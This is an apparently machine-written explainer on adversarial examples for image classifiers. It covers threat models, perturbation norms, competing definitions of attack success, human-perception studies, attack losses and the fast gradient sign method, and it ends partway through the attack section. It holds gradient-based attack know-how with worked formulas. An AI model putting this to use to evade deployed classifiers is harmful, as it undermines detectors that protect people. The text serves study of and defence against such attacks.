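# Adversarial examples in deep learning: how attacks are defined, classified and measured, and why they differ from input to input

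## Classifiers, gradients and threat models

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, while a person would still label it as before. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates the idea with a photograph of a panda. An animal classifier labels the photograph correctly. An attacker then changes the pixel values by small, carefully chosen amounts, and the classifier names something else, although the two pictures look identical.

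Adversarial examples also exist for speech recognisers, malware detectors and text classifiers, but most of the research concerns images. Serban, Poll and Visser (2020) limit their survey, *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, to images for that reason and because images make the effect easy to show.

### From pixels to a label

A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 numbers, usually scaled between 0 and 1. A deep neural network passes this list through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives and applies a simple non-linear function to these sums. Training sets the weights, which stay fixed while the model is in use.

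The last layer produces one score per class, the logit. Logits can take any value, so the softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$ and $p_k$ is its probability. The model's label is the class with the largest probability, which is always the class with the largest logit. *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2018) departs from the common convention by using "logits" for the output of softmax and "prelogits" for its input.

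A toy classifier reads four pixels and chooses between the digits "3" and "7". The logit for each digit is a weighted sum of the pixels. For the pixels (0.2, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9), the weights (0, 1, 2, 1) give "3" a logit of 2.9, and the weights (3, 1, 0, 1) give "7" a logit of 2.1. Softmax converts these logits to probabilities of 0.69 for "3" and 0.31 for "7", so the label is "3".

A loss function scores a prediction with one number, which is low when the model gives the true class a high probability. Image classifiers commonly use the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. If the image is a "3", the toy classifier's loss is −ln 0.69, or about 0.37. A model that gave the true class a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

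### The gradient in training and in attack

A gradient lists, for each number that could change, how fast the loss would rise if that number increased slightly. Training holds the images fixed, computes the gradient with respect to the weights, and moves the weights a small step against it to reduce the loss. It repeats this over many batches of images.

An attacker keeps the weights fixed, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and changes the pixels to increase the loss. Training computes the gradient with respect to the weights using the same chain-rule calculation, backpropagation, so anyone who can train a network already has the tools to attack it.

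In the toy classifier, the gradient with respect to the four pixels is (0.93, 0, −0.62, 0). Brightening the first pixel raises the loss, and so does darkening the third. The second and fourth pixels don't affect the loss, because both classes give them the same weight. By contrast, the training gradient for the weights of "3" is about (−0.06, −0.19, −0.22, −0.28), which is the pixel values multiplied by −0.31.

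If the attacker adds 0.3 to the first pixel and subtracts 0.4 from the third, the logit for "3" falls to 2.1 and the logit for "7" rises to 3.0. The probability of "3" drops to 0.29, the loss rises to 1.24, and the predicted label becomes "7".

The toy model is linear, so the direction that favours "7" over "3" is the same for every starting image. In a deep network, the gradient changes from point to point. It is accurate only close to the image, so a long step along it may not have the predicted effect.

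### How large is a change?

Researchers measure the difference between the altered image and the original, the perturbation, with a norm. For a perturbation $r$ with entries $r_i$ the general formula is

$$\|r\|_p = \left(\sum_i |r_i|^p\right)^{1/p}$$

With $p = 1$ this is the sum of the absolute changes, and with $p = 2$ it is the Euclidean distance. As $p$ grows towards infinity, the result approaches the largest single change, the L-infinity norm (L∞). L0 is the number of pixels that differ. It is still called a norm, although strictly it isn't one, since doubling every change leaves the count unchanged.

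The attack above changed two pixels by 0.3 and 0.4. Here it is beside two other changes, each of which also makes the toy classifier answer "7":

| Change to the four pixels | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (+0.5, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (+0.3, 0, −0.4, 0) | 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| (+0.25, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25) | 4 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The three perturbations are equal in L2 norm, but the first is the smallest in L0 and the largest in L∞. Saying that one attack needs less perturbation than another is therefore meaningless without specifying the norm.

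It should name the dataset as well. Three recur throughout the literature:

- MNIST consists of greyscale handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels each, in ten classes.
- CIFAR-10, as Yuan, He and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples*, describe it, has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, also in ten classes.
- ImageNet is a collection of some 14 million photographs, and the usual classification task built on it has 1,000 classes.

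Changing every number in an MNIST image by 0.01 produces a perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.28. The same change gives an L2 norm of 0.55 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 numbers, and about 3.9 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet networks. The L∞ norm is 0.01 in all three cases.

### What the attacker wants, knows and can touch

A threat model sets out an attacker's goal, knowledge and powers. Without one, the claim that a classifier is secure has no definite meaning.

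Attacks can be classified by their goal. In an untargeted attack, any wrong label will do, so the attacker raises the loss for the true label. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong label beforehand, such as "speed limit" for a picture of a stop sign, and lowers the loss for that label. The survey *Wild Patterns* (2017) calls these goals "error-generic" and "error-specific". They are the same when there are only two classes, but Wei and colleagues judge targeted attacks to be much harder when there are more. The smallest targeted perturbation can never be smaller than the smallest untargeted one, because every targeted success is also an untargeted success. Yuan and colleagues mention an untargeted method that uses this fact by running a targeted attack towards several classes and keeping the smallest perturbation.

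Attackers differ in how much they know about the system. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) for the US standards institute NIST, defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. Such an attacker can compute the input gradient directly. A black-box attacker has little or no inside knowledge and may only be able to submit inputs and read the outputs, as a customer of a commercial prediction service does. Those outputs may include the probabilities or just the label. Grey-box attackers have partial knowledge and may, for instance, know the architecture but not the weights.

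Few real attackers have white-box access, but researchers assume it because it tests a model against the worst case. Real attackers may not use gradients at all. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images and had not used optimisation. Work on gradient attacks is therefore better evidence of how fragile a model can be than of what criminals currently do to it.

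Attacks also differ in when the attacker intervenes. Adversarial examples are prediction-time attacks, also known as evasion, in which the attacker alters only the input to a trained model. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data or the model itself before anyone uses it. The 2018 paper by Wei and colleagues blurs this distinction because its "insider threat" combines white-box access with poisoning. The two are separate, since an attacker can know every weight of a model without being able to change any of them. Defenders can also act during training. Adversarial training generates adversarial examples while the model learns and adds them, with their correct labels, to the training data.

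### Where the field began

Attacks on classifiers predate the rise of deep learning. Serban and colleagues trace the first publications to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and then Lowd and Meek, got spam past linear filters by altering the e-mails. Until 2013 the targets were mostly security systems, such as spam and virus filters. Vassilev and colleagues credit two groups with independently discovering in 2013 that gradient-based optimisation is an effective way to find adversarial examples.

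In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) describe an attacker who starts from a malicious sample and descends the gradient of the classifier's "malicious" score, staying within a set distance of the original. They tested the attack on PDF files, using 500 malicious and 500 harmless ones. The classifiers counted keywords in each file, and the attacker could add keywords but not remove them. Five to ten additions were almost always enough to get past a linear support vector machine, a standard classifier of the time. An attacker who had only 100 samples, and used them to train a substitute for the real classifier, did nearly as well.

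The neural networks in the same experiment looked much more robust because their score was nearly flat for many malicious files, so the gradient gave the search no useful direction. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled the search towards typical harmless files, the attack succeeded. The apparent robustness was largely a failure of the search, and researchers later mistook similar failures for robustness when evaluating defences.

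The paper also includes a small demonstration on MNIST, in which the classifier labels an altered "3" as a "7". The perturbation was limited to an L1 norm equivalent to turning about twenty pixels from black to white. Yuan and colleagues remark that a person could easily tell the altered digits from the originals.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial examples" and emphasized how small the change could be. They looked for the smallest L2 perturbation that produced a chosen wrong label, whereas the Biggio group looked for the most confident error within a fixed distance. Both formulations are still in use. Szegedy's group found a hardly visible adversarial perturbation for every image they tried on every network they studied, including AlexNet, which had won the ImageNet contest in 2012.

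Their measurements on MNIST show that these perturbations do far more damage than random noise. They reported the root-mean-square change per pixel, which for a 784-pixel image is the L2 norm divided by 28. An average change of 0.058 was enough to make a network with two hidden layers misclassify every training image. Random noise of 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors in the same network. Accuracy was still 51% with noise so heavy that people could hardly read the digits. A model's accuracy under random noise is therefore a poor predictor of its accuracy under attack.

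The perturbations also partly carried over to other models. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of the MNIST training set. Adversarial examples made for the first network raised the second's error to only 5.9%. Enlarging the perturbations to a size of 0.1 raised it to 43%, compared with under 3% for random noise of the same size.

Linear classifiers had the same weakness as deep networks. A linear softmax classifier in the same tests failed at an average change of 0.062. Heavy regularisation, a penalty on large weights, raised the figure to 0.14, but that classifier got 20% of unaltered test images wrong. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) notes that people often read the findings as a flaw of deep networks in particular, even though linear classifiers have it too.

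Within a few years there were dozens of attack algorithms to compare. In 2018 Wei and colleagues at Georgia Tech measured how often attacks succeed, how much of the image they change and how uncertain the resulting predictions are, and used these figures to sort attacks into easy and hard ones. They also varied the length of training, the size of the network's feature maps and the software framework, and report that the same attack behaves differently from one trained model to the next.

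Wei, Liu and colleagues widened the comparison in their second paper, *Adversarial Deception in Deep Learning* (2020), which evaluates 15 attacks by adverse effect, meaning what an attack achieves, and by cost, meaning what it needs. Three case studies examine how outcomes differ between individual attack instances. The researchers try to use these differences in a defence that combines several transformations of the input and is meant to repair and verify the prediction whatever the attack. They report high success rates and few false alarms. Such claims need testing against strong attacks because, as Vassilev and colleagues note, researchers have repeatedly published defences after trying them only on fairly weak attackers, and stronger attacks have then broken them.

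## What counts as an adversarial example

Researchers use several definitions of an adversarial example, which give the same result on easy inputs but not on hard ones. Two teams can therefore run the same attack on the same network and report different success rates. Their definitions determine whether they count images that the network had already mislabelled, or an altered "3" that people now read as a "5".

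### The smallest change and the greatest error

Let $x$ be an image, $y$ its true label, $r$ a perturbation and $f(x+r)$ the label that the model gives the altered image. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error:

$$\min_r \|r\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) \neq y$$

The size of the solution is the input's minimum adversarial distance. A fixed-budget attack starts from the largest size it allows, the budget $\varepsilon$, and looks for the greatest loss within it:

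$$\max_r L(x+r,\, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|r\| \leq \varepsilon$$

In both problems, the altered pixels must stay between 0 and 1. A targeted attacker who wants the label $t$ replaces the first condition with $f(x+r) = t$. In the second problem, the attacker minimises the loss for $t$.

The four-pixel toy classifier shows how the two problems are related. Its logit for "3" exceeds its logit for "7" by 0.8. Raising the first pixel by 0.16 and lowering the third by 0.16 removes that lead, and no smaller L∞ change can, so the minimum adversarial distance is 0.16. With a budget of 0.1, an attacker can cut the lead only to 0.3, and the label stays "3". With a budget of 0.2, the attacker can put "7" ahead by 0.2. The minimum distance therefore determines whether an attack can succeed at any given budget, while a test at one budget shows only whether the distance is above or below that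 budget.

Real attacks aren't guaranteed to find these solutions, so the distance an attack reports is an upper bound on the true minimum. The loss is also an imperfect proxy for error. Suppose an attacker can push a three-class model to the probabilities (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) or to (0.45, 0.55, 0), with the true class first. The first point has the higher cross-entropy loss, 0.92 against 0.80, but the model gets the label wrong only at the second.

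### A combined objective

Wei and colleagues put both aims into one formula:

$$\min \; \beta\,\Delta_x + a\,(1-\beta)\,g(\vec{y}_{adv},\, y^*)$$

Here $\Delta_x$ is the distance between the original and the altered input, and $g$ measures how far the model's new probabilities are from a reference class $y^*$. The weight $\beta$, between 0 and 1, sets how much a small change matters relative to the effect on the prediction. The flag $a$ marks the attack as targeted or untargeted. The model must also give the altered input a different label from the original, and a person must see the same class in both images.

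In a targeted attack, $y^*$ is the class the attacker wants, so $g$ should shrink. In an untargeted attack, $y^*$ is the class the model first predicted, so $g$ should grow. Since the formula is minimized, the flag has to be +1 for a targeted attack and −1 for an untargeted one. The 2018 preprint sets it to 1 in both cases, which is evidently a misprint, because an untargeted attack would then search for images that increase the model's confidence in its original prediction.

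When $\beta = 1$, the formula minimizes only the size of the change, subject to the condition on the label, which is the minimum-norm problem. When $\beta = 0$, it ignores size, and Wei and colleagues warn that the attack may then change the image enough for people to notice. This case is close to the fixed-budget problem, but the formula doesn't limit the size of the perturbation. Values in between balance the two aims. That balance also depends on the scales of the distance and of $g$, so the same $\beta$ can leave a faint perturbation on one image and a coarse one on another.

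No program can check the condition about the person. Like nearly everyone, Wei and colleagues treat a small perturbation as one way of meeting it. Their condition on the label is also odd because it compares the model's new answer with its old one, not with the correct answer.

### Wrong compared with what?

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sort the definitions in the literature by this comparison. Let $h(x)$ be the model's label, $c(x)$ the true label and $x'$ the altered input. An attack succeeds

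- under the prediction-change definition if $h(x') \neq h(x)$;
- under the corrupted-instance definition if $h(x') \neq c(x)$;
- under the error-region definition if $h(x') \neq c(x')$.

All three coincide when the model is right about the original and the alteration leaves the true label alone.

The differences are easier to see in a task whose input is a single number, such as the brightness of a paint sample. Suppose samples of 0.5 and above are "light" and the rest are "dark", but a model has learned to put the boundary at 0.6. The model is wrong between 0.5 and 0.6 and right everywhere else.

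| Original → altered | Model's label | True label | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 → 0.58 | light → dark | light → light | yes | yes | yes |
| 0.45 → 0.55 | dark → dark | dark → light | no | no | yes |
| 0.45 → 0.62 | dark → light | dark → light | yes | yes | no |
| 0.55 → 0.62 | dark → light | light → light | yes | no | no |
| 0.55 → 0.57 | dark → dark | light → light | no | yes | yes |

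The first row is the standard case. When 0.45 becomes 0.62, the sample has turned light and the model labels it correctly, yet this is a successful attack under two of the definitions. When 0.45 becomes 0.55, the true label changes but the model's answer doesn't, and this error counts only under the error-region definition.

The definitions also give different measures of a model's robustness. If samples are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average distance to a successful attack is 0.26 under prediction change, 0.255 under corrupted instance and 0.205 under error region. If the learned line is moved to 0.5, the model is never wrong. The first two averages then fall to 0.25, which implies that the model has become slightly easier to attack. The third becomes infinite because there are no longer any inputs that the model gets wrong.

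With high-dimensional inputs, changing a model's answer can require many more changes to the input than causing an error. Diochnos and colleagues studied rules that return "yes" only if every bit on a list is 1, with inputs drawn uniformly at random. Suppose the learned rule lists 100 bits and the true rule lists 5. Their theorems imply that an attacker must flip 50 bits on average to change the learned rule's answer, but no more than 6 on average to cause an error. The learned rule returns "no" for almost every input, so an attacker can usually cause an error by setting the true rule's 5 bits to 1, which makes the correct answer "yes" while the learned rule still returns "no".

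They recommend the error-region definition because it guarantees that the model has made a mistake. Its drawback is practical: it needs the true label of an altered image that nobody has labelled. The corrupted-instance definition needs only the label in the test set, which is why benchmarks rely on it. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, write the usual measure, robust error, as

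$$\mathcal{L}_\varepsilon(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|r\| \leq \varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\{f(x+r) \neq y\}\right]$$

It is the share of inputs for which some perturbation within the budget gives a predicted label different from the original input's true label. Robust accuracy is one minus this share.

### Inputs the model already gets wrong

In the last two rows of the table, the model is already wrong about the original input. An attack that corrects this mistake succeeds under the prediction-change definition, which is also how Wei and colleagues phrase their condition, while under the corrupted-instance definition the original input counts as a success even if the attacker changes nothing.

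The second convention visibly affects published figures. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a CIFAR-10 network that correctly labels 93.68% of unaltered test images and 73.71% under AutoAttack, a standard battery of four attacks. Its robust error is therefore 26.3% of all test images, but 6.3 points of that come from images it mislabels without any attack. The attacks overturned about 21% of the answers that had been right. Either figure is legitimate if its denominator is stated.

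Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, avoid the problem by requiring that the model label the original input correctly. A change within the stated limit must then make the model's label wrong without changing the true label. It is hard to determine whether the true label has changed.

### Changes that alter the true class

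Most research looks for models that are too sensitive, changing their answer when nothing important in the image has changed. Models can also be too insensitive, giving the same answer when something important has changed. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) report in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* that, on MNIST and ImageNet, the class-specific content of almost any image can be replaced without changing the network's hidden activations (the values its inner layers compute). A follow-up paper, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019), adds that training for robustness within a norm limit makes this insensitivity worse.

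Tramèr and colleagues explain why a norm limit would have this effect. For a given image, let $\varepsilon^*$ be the size of the smallest change that gives it a different true class. Ordinary norms assign sizes above $\varepsilon^*$ to some harmless changes, such as a slight shift of the whole picture. Every choice of limit therefore allows at least one kind of failure. A model that is robust only up to $\varepsilon^*$ may still fail on those harmless changes, while one that is robust beyond $\varepsilon^*$ must keep the image's old label even after a change that alters its true class.

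They tested the argument on MNIST. For each test digit, their program searched the training set for the image of another class that came closest after small rotations and shifts, then altered the digit to look more like that image. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unaltered, and an alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new class. The program succeeded on 55 of 100 digits in the L0 version, changing about 26 of the 784 pixels on average. It succeeded on 37 of 100 with an L∞ budget of 0.4. The hand-made alterations succeeded 88% of the time.

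One defence has been mathematically proved to keep the test-set label for at least 87% of MNIST digits under any L∞ change up to 0.4. On the 100 automated examples, it kept the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people's labels only 63% of the time (the study's introduction gives 60%). On the hand-made examples, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is sound, but it guarantees corrupted-instance robustness at a budget where the original label is often no longer correct.

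MNIST budgets are unusually large, though. With an L∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker could turn every digit into the same flat grey, and no classifier could label them all correctly. A budget of 0.4 is close to that limit. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image task on which models had reached strong robustness. They found that even training against perturbations below 0.1 made models do worse on these examples than an undefended network, but the examples themselves used the large budgets.

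### Images that show nothing

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, produced images that people cannot recognise but that networks classify with 99.99% confidence. One network labelled what looks like television static as a lion. They found these images with evolutionary algorithms, which mutate and select candidates over many generations, and with gradient ascent on the class score.

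None of the three definitions handles these "fooling images" well. The prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions require a meaningful original for comparison, and the error-region definition requires a true class, but static has neither. Tramèr and colleagues give such inputs a separate "garbage" label. A ten-class digit model cannot output that label, so it would misclassify every garbage image however it was trained. They therefore require a classifier to match human labels only on inputs to which people would assign a class. On that view, fooling images are evidence that a network's confidence is unreliable far from its training data, which is a different problem from adversarial examples.

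### Can a norm ball stand in for human judgement?

The images within distance $\varepsilon$ of an original form an Lp ball around it. Using this ball to define adversarial examples assumes that people would give every image inside it the same label, and ideally that any image outside it would look different from the original to them.

The second half of the assumption fails easily. Sharif and colleagues cite 32-by-32 images that another group had slightly rotated and shifted. A person still sees the same dog or horse, but in each image at least 3,010 of the 3,072 pixel values have changed, at least one of them by 0.87 or more. A model can therefore be robust to every change within a small distance of an image and still misclassify the image after a small rotation.

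To test the first half, they recruited 399 people online and split them into groups, each of which labelled one kind of image. Some saw unaltered images. Others saw images altered to fool a robust network but not people, and a third group saw images altered to fool both, at the same or nearly the same distance. The figures give the share of answers that matched the original label:

| Norm and dataset | Size of change | Unaltered | Made to fool the network | Made to fool people too |
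|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, MNIST | 4–5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

Balls of these sizes therefore contain many images that no longer show what the original showed. Sharif and colleagues note that ordinary attacks don't necessarily produce such images, and the middle group mostly labeled theirs correctly. The CIFAR-10 limits were also loose by later standards. The usual L∞ budget for that dataset is now 8/255, or about 0.03, and a perturbation within that budget has an L2 norm of at most 1.7.

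Bartoldson and colleagues provide evidence at exactly that budget. They took the 2,629 test images that their network got wrong under AutoAttack and had three members of the research team and GPT-4, a general-purpose OpenAI model, label them and mark each answer as high or low confidence. An image counted as valid if two of the four raters named the original class, or if one human did so with high confidence. The confidence requirement was meant to exclude lucky guesses. By this test, 727 of the 2,629 images, or 28%, were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the human raters chose the same wrong class.

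Average human accuracy on the full attacked test set is 90.46%, assuming people would have labelled the other 7,371 test images perfectly. This is close to the team's predicted ceiling of about 90% for networks, which they extrapolated from many training runs. Removing the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and human accuracy to 96.46%.

There is some reason to doubt the 727, because the raters were few and the humans among them had designed the study. Their reported accuracy on the unaltered versions was also below 90%, so some of these thumbnails may have been unreadable before any attack. Still, each human's accuracy fell by at least 21% from the unaltered to the attacked versions, which is hard to explain by poor thumbnails.

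A robust network no longer reacts to faint patterns, so an attack on it has to add something to the image that resembles another class. Gaziv and colleagues, cited by Bartoldson and colleagues, found that images made to attack robust networks fool people more easily than images made to attack ordinary ones. As models become more robust, it is therefore less safe to assume that the human-perception condition holds.

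### Noticing a change and naming the object

Sharif's and Bartoldson's groups asked people what an image shows. Asking whether people can detect the perturbation is a separate, stricter test, because a person may notice that something is off and still name the object correctly. This test matters where a human inspector might stop the attack.

Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, let people increase a perturbation step by step until the picture looked just noticeably different from the original. They used three photographs and kept the answers of 42 of the 68 participants, dropping those who failed attention checks. One comparison ruled out every p-norm as a match for human perception. On a photograph of a cat, two perturbations each changed 288 red values by an amount $a$, so both had size $a \cdot 288^{1/p}$ for any $p$. If any of these norms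 matched human perception, people would have stopped at the same $a$ for both. Instead, the median $a$ was 62 when the changes were scattered at random and 37 when they were around the cat's eyes.

More recent tests support the same conclusion, though with weaker evidence. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, report that people almost always missed the smallest perturbations and detected stronger ones with some consistency. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) compares four attacks on models that answer questions about images, all with an L∞ budget of 16 on the 0–255 scale. Ten participants had to pick the 20 most altered images out of 40. They picked 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the remaining two. Because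 all 40 images were altered, these figures rank the attacks but don't measure how often people would notice one unprompted. The ranking still shows that changes made with the same budget can differ greatly in how visible they are.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, asked whether models that are robust inside a ball draw their class boundaries where people do. They used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet classifiers disagreed, and 60 people chose between the two labels. The four classifiers used to make the pictures matched individual choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. The design guaranteed an average near 50%, because exactly one of the two disagreeing models matches each person's choice. A better measure comes from 17 other robust models that had no part in making the pictures.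 They agreed with participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The pictures don't lie in a small ball around any photograph, so the result doesn't change the models' robust accuracy, but it does count against reading robust accuracy as a sign that a model categorizes images as people do.

### Why the ball survives

Norms are useful because a computer can evaluate them quickly, an attack can stay exactly within a norm bound, and a proof of robustness needs a precisely specified set of inputs. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, also argues for L∞ in particular. Under L0, L1 and L2, two digits of different classes can be closer together than a digit and a noisy copy of itself. If the "1"s are excluded, the closest pair from different classes in L1 is a "7" and a "9", but in L∞ the same two are 0.996 apart, almost the maximum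 possible. This comparison covers only digits that occur in the dataset. Tramèr and colleagues altered digits by hand and showed that a deliberate search can find much closer pairs.

The alternatives have similar faults. Sharif and colleagues examined structural similarity, an index of image quality that reaches 1 for identical pictures. Two pictures of different animals scored 0.89, while one of these pictures and a noisy copy of it scored only 0.77. Sen and colleagues found that neither this index nor distances inside a neural network fitted their participants' judgements, and that the rarely used L3 norm came closest.

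Tramèr and colleagues give a more basic reason why a perfect measure is out of reach. They prove that finding one is as hard as solving the recognition task itself. If a distance always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, one labelled example per class would be enough to classify every image, by picking the nearest example.

People rarely change their answer within a small ball around an image, so a wrong label there is good evidence that the model has failed. Keeping the same label throughout the ball is much weaker evidence that the model has succeeded, because it may still fail on a rotated image or may be keeping a label that people would have changed. For that reason, Sharif and colleagues recommend testing attacks on people as well as measuring distances, and Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing from the benchmark any image that an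 attack can make unrecognisable.

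## Attacks that follow the model's gradient

Once a norm fixes which altered images are allowed, finding an adversarial example becomes an optimisation problem. Nearly all white-box attacks solve it with the same loop. They compute the gradient of some function of the model's output with respect to the pixels, turn that gradient into a change to the image, apply the change and repeat. Wei and colleagues write one pass through the loop as

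$$x_t = x_{t-1} + \theta\, R\!\left(\frac{\partial h}{\partial x_{t-1}}\right), \qquad x_0 = x$$

Here $h$ is the function whose gradient the attack follows and $\theta$ is the step size. The crafting rule $R$ converts the gradient into a change and keeps every pixel within its allowed range. A one-step attack stops at $x_1$.

In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) broke down 20 published attacks in a similar way and concluded that most gradient attacks are similar or almost identical. They classified the attacks by goal and norm, loss, starting point, how the attack turns the gradient into a direction, the optimiser that applies this direction, and the step-size schedule. The equation above leaves out the starting point and the schedule. It also doesn't specify which image the attack should return, and some implementations return the last one even when an earlier one was better.

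### A model with known answers

A model with two pixels and two classes is small enough to solve by hand. Its score is the logit of the correct class minus the logit of the other class:

$$s(x) = 3x_1 + 4x_2 - 2.6$$

The model is right while the score is positive. The image (0.6, 0.7) scores 2, so an attack has to lower the score by 2 points with the smallest possible change to the image. Which change is smallest depends on the norm.

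| Norm | Points removed per unit of size | Smallest perturbation | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 5 | (−0.24, −0.32) | 2/5 = 0.4 |
| L∞ | 3 + 4 = 7 | (−0.286, −0.286) | 2/7 = 0.286 |
| L1 | 4 | (0, −0.5) | 2/4 = 0.5 |

In L2, the best direction is directly opposite the weight vector (3, 4), which has length 5. In L∞, only the largest change counts, so both pixels should move by the full amount. In L1, all of the change should go to the second pixel, which has the larger weight. These perturbations bring the score to zero, and a slightly larger step in the same direction changes the label. In L0, changing one pixel is enough, but it has to be the second, because turning the first completely black still leaves a score of 0.2.

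For a linear model with weights $w$, the distance in norm $p$ is

$$\frac{|s(x)|}{\|w\|_q}, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1$$

as long as the pixel limits don't get in the way. The norm $q$ is called the dual of $p$. In a deep network, the gradient of the score at the current image can stand in for $w$. The result is then only an estimate, but several attacks use it to decide how far to go.

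### The loss

Some early attacks simply lowered the score of the current class. Most later ones use one of three losses. With logits $z_k$, true class $y$ and logits sorted from the largest, $z_{(1)} \geq z_{(2)} \geq z_{(3)}$, they are

$$\text{CE} = -\ln p_y, \qquad \text{DL} = z_y - \max_{k \neq y} z_k, \qquad \text{DLR} = \frac{z_y - \max_{k \neq y} z_k}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

A gradient-based attack changes the input to raise the cross-entropy (CE), or to lower the difference of logits (DL) or the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR). The difference of logits is the correct class's logit minus the largest logit among the other classes, so it changes sign exactly where the prediction changes from correct to wrong.

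Cross-entropy has no such threshold, so, as in the earlier three-class example, it can be higher where the label is still right. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SDM*, give a case from a trained network, with two altered versions of one image, both within an L∞ budget of 8/255. The true class is number 4 of ten, and the strongest rival is number 6. The logits they report give these values for the three losses:

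| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of class 4 | 30.3% | 34.7% |
| Probability of class 6 | 20.2% | 57.5% |
| Label | 4 (attack fails) | 6 (attack succeeds) |
| CE | 1.196 | 1.057 |
| DL | 0.402 | −0.503 |
| DLR | 0.358 | −0.135 |

An attack that maximises cross-entropy prefers the first version, which fails. The other two losses rank the pair correctly. The reason is visible in the gradient of the cross-entropy, which is a weighted sum over all the wrong classes:

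$$\nabla \text{CE} = \sum_{k \neq y} p_k\,(\nabla z_k - \nabla z_y)$$

For the first version, class 6 has only 29% of the total weight. The rest goes toward raising classes that are unlikely to overtake class 4.

Liu and colleagues looked for CIFAR-10 images on which an attack using cross-entropy failed but one using the difference of logits succeeded. On one adversarially trained network they found 190 such images, and the failed attacks produced higher cross-entropy on average than the successful ones. They put the rate across their tests at 1.5% to 3%, so cross-entropy is a usable loss, though it systematically misses a small share of adversarial examples.

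Cross-entropy can also fail for a numerical reason. Multiplying the weights and the constant of the two-pixel model by 100 leaves every label and every minimum distance the same, but the score of the example image becomes 200 and the probability of the wrong class becomes about $10^{-87}$. In 32-bit arithmetic, this probability rounds to zero, so the gradient of the cross-entropy is also zero and the attack has no direction to follow. The difference of logits still has the gradient (300, 400).

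However, that gradient is a hundred times larger than before, which can disrupt an attack whose settings assume a certain scale. The ratio avoids this problem because it stays the same when all the logits are multiplied by the same number. It needs at least three classes, so it isn't defined for the two-pixel model.

### One step: FGSM

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It computes one gradient and changes every pixel by the full budget, up or down according to the gradient's sign:

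$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big)$$

The targeted version uses the loss for the wanted class $t$ and subtracts instead of adding:

$$x' = x - \varepsilon \,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, t)\big)$$

On the two-pixel model the cross-entropy gradient is (−0.36, −0.48), so FGSM darkens both pixels. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$ the input moves to (0.35, 0.45), where the score is still positive at 0.25, so the attack fails. Raising $\varepsilon$ to 0.3 moves the input to (0.3, 0.4), where the score is −0.1, and the attack succeeds. The threshold for success is $\varepsilon = 0.286$.

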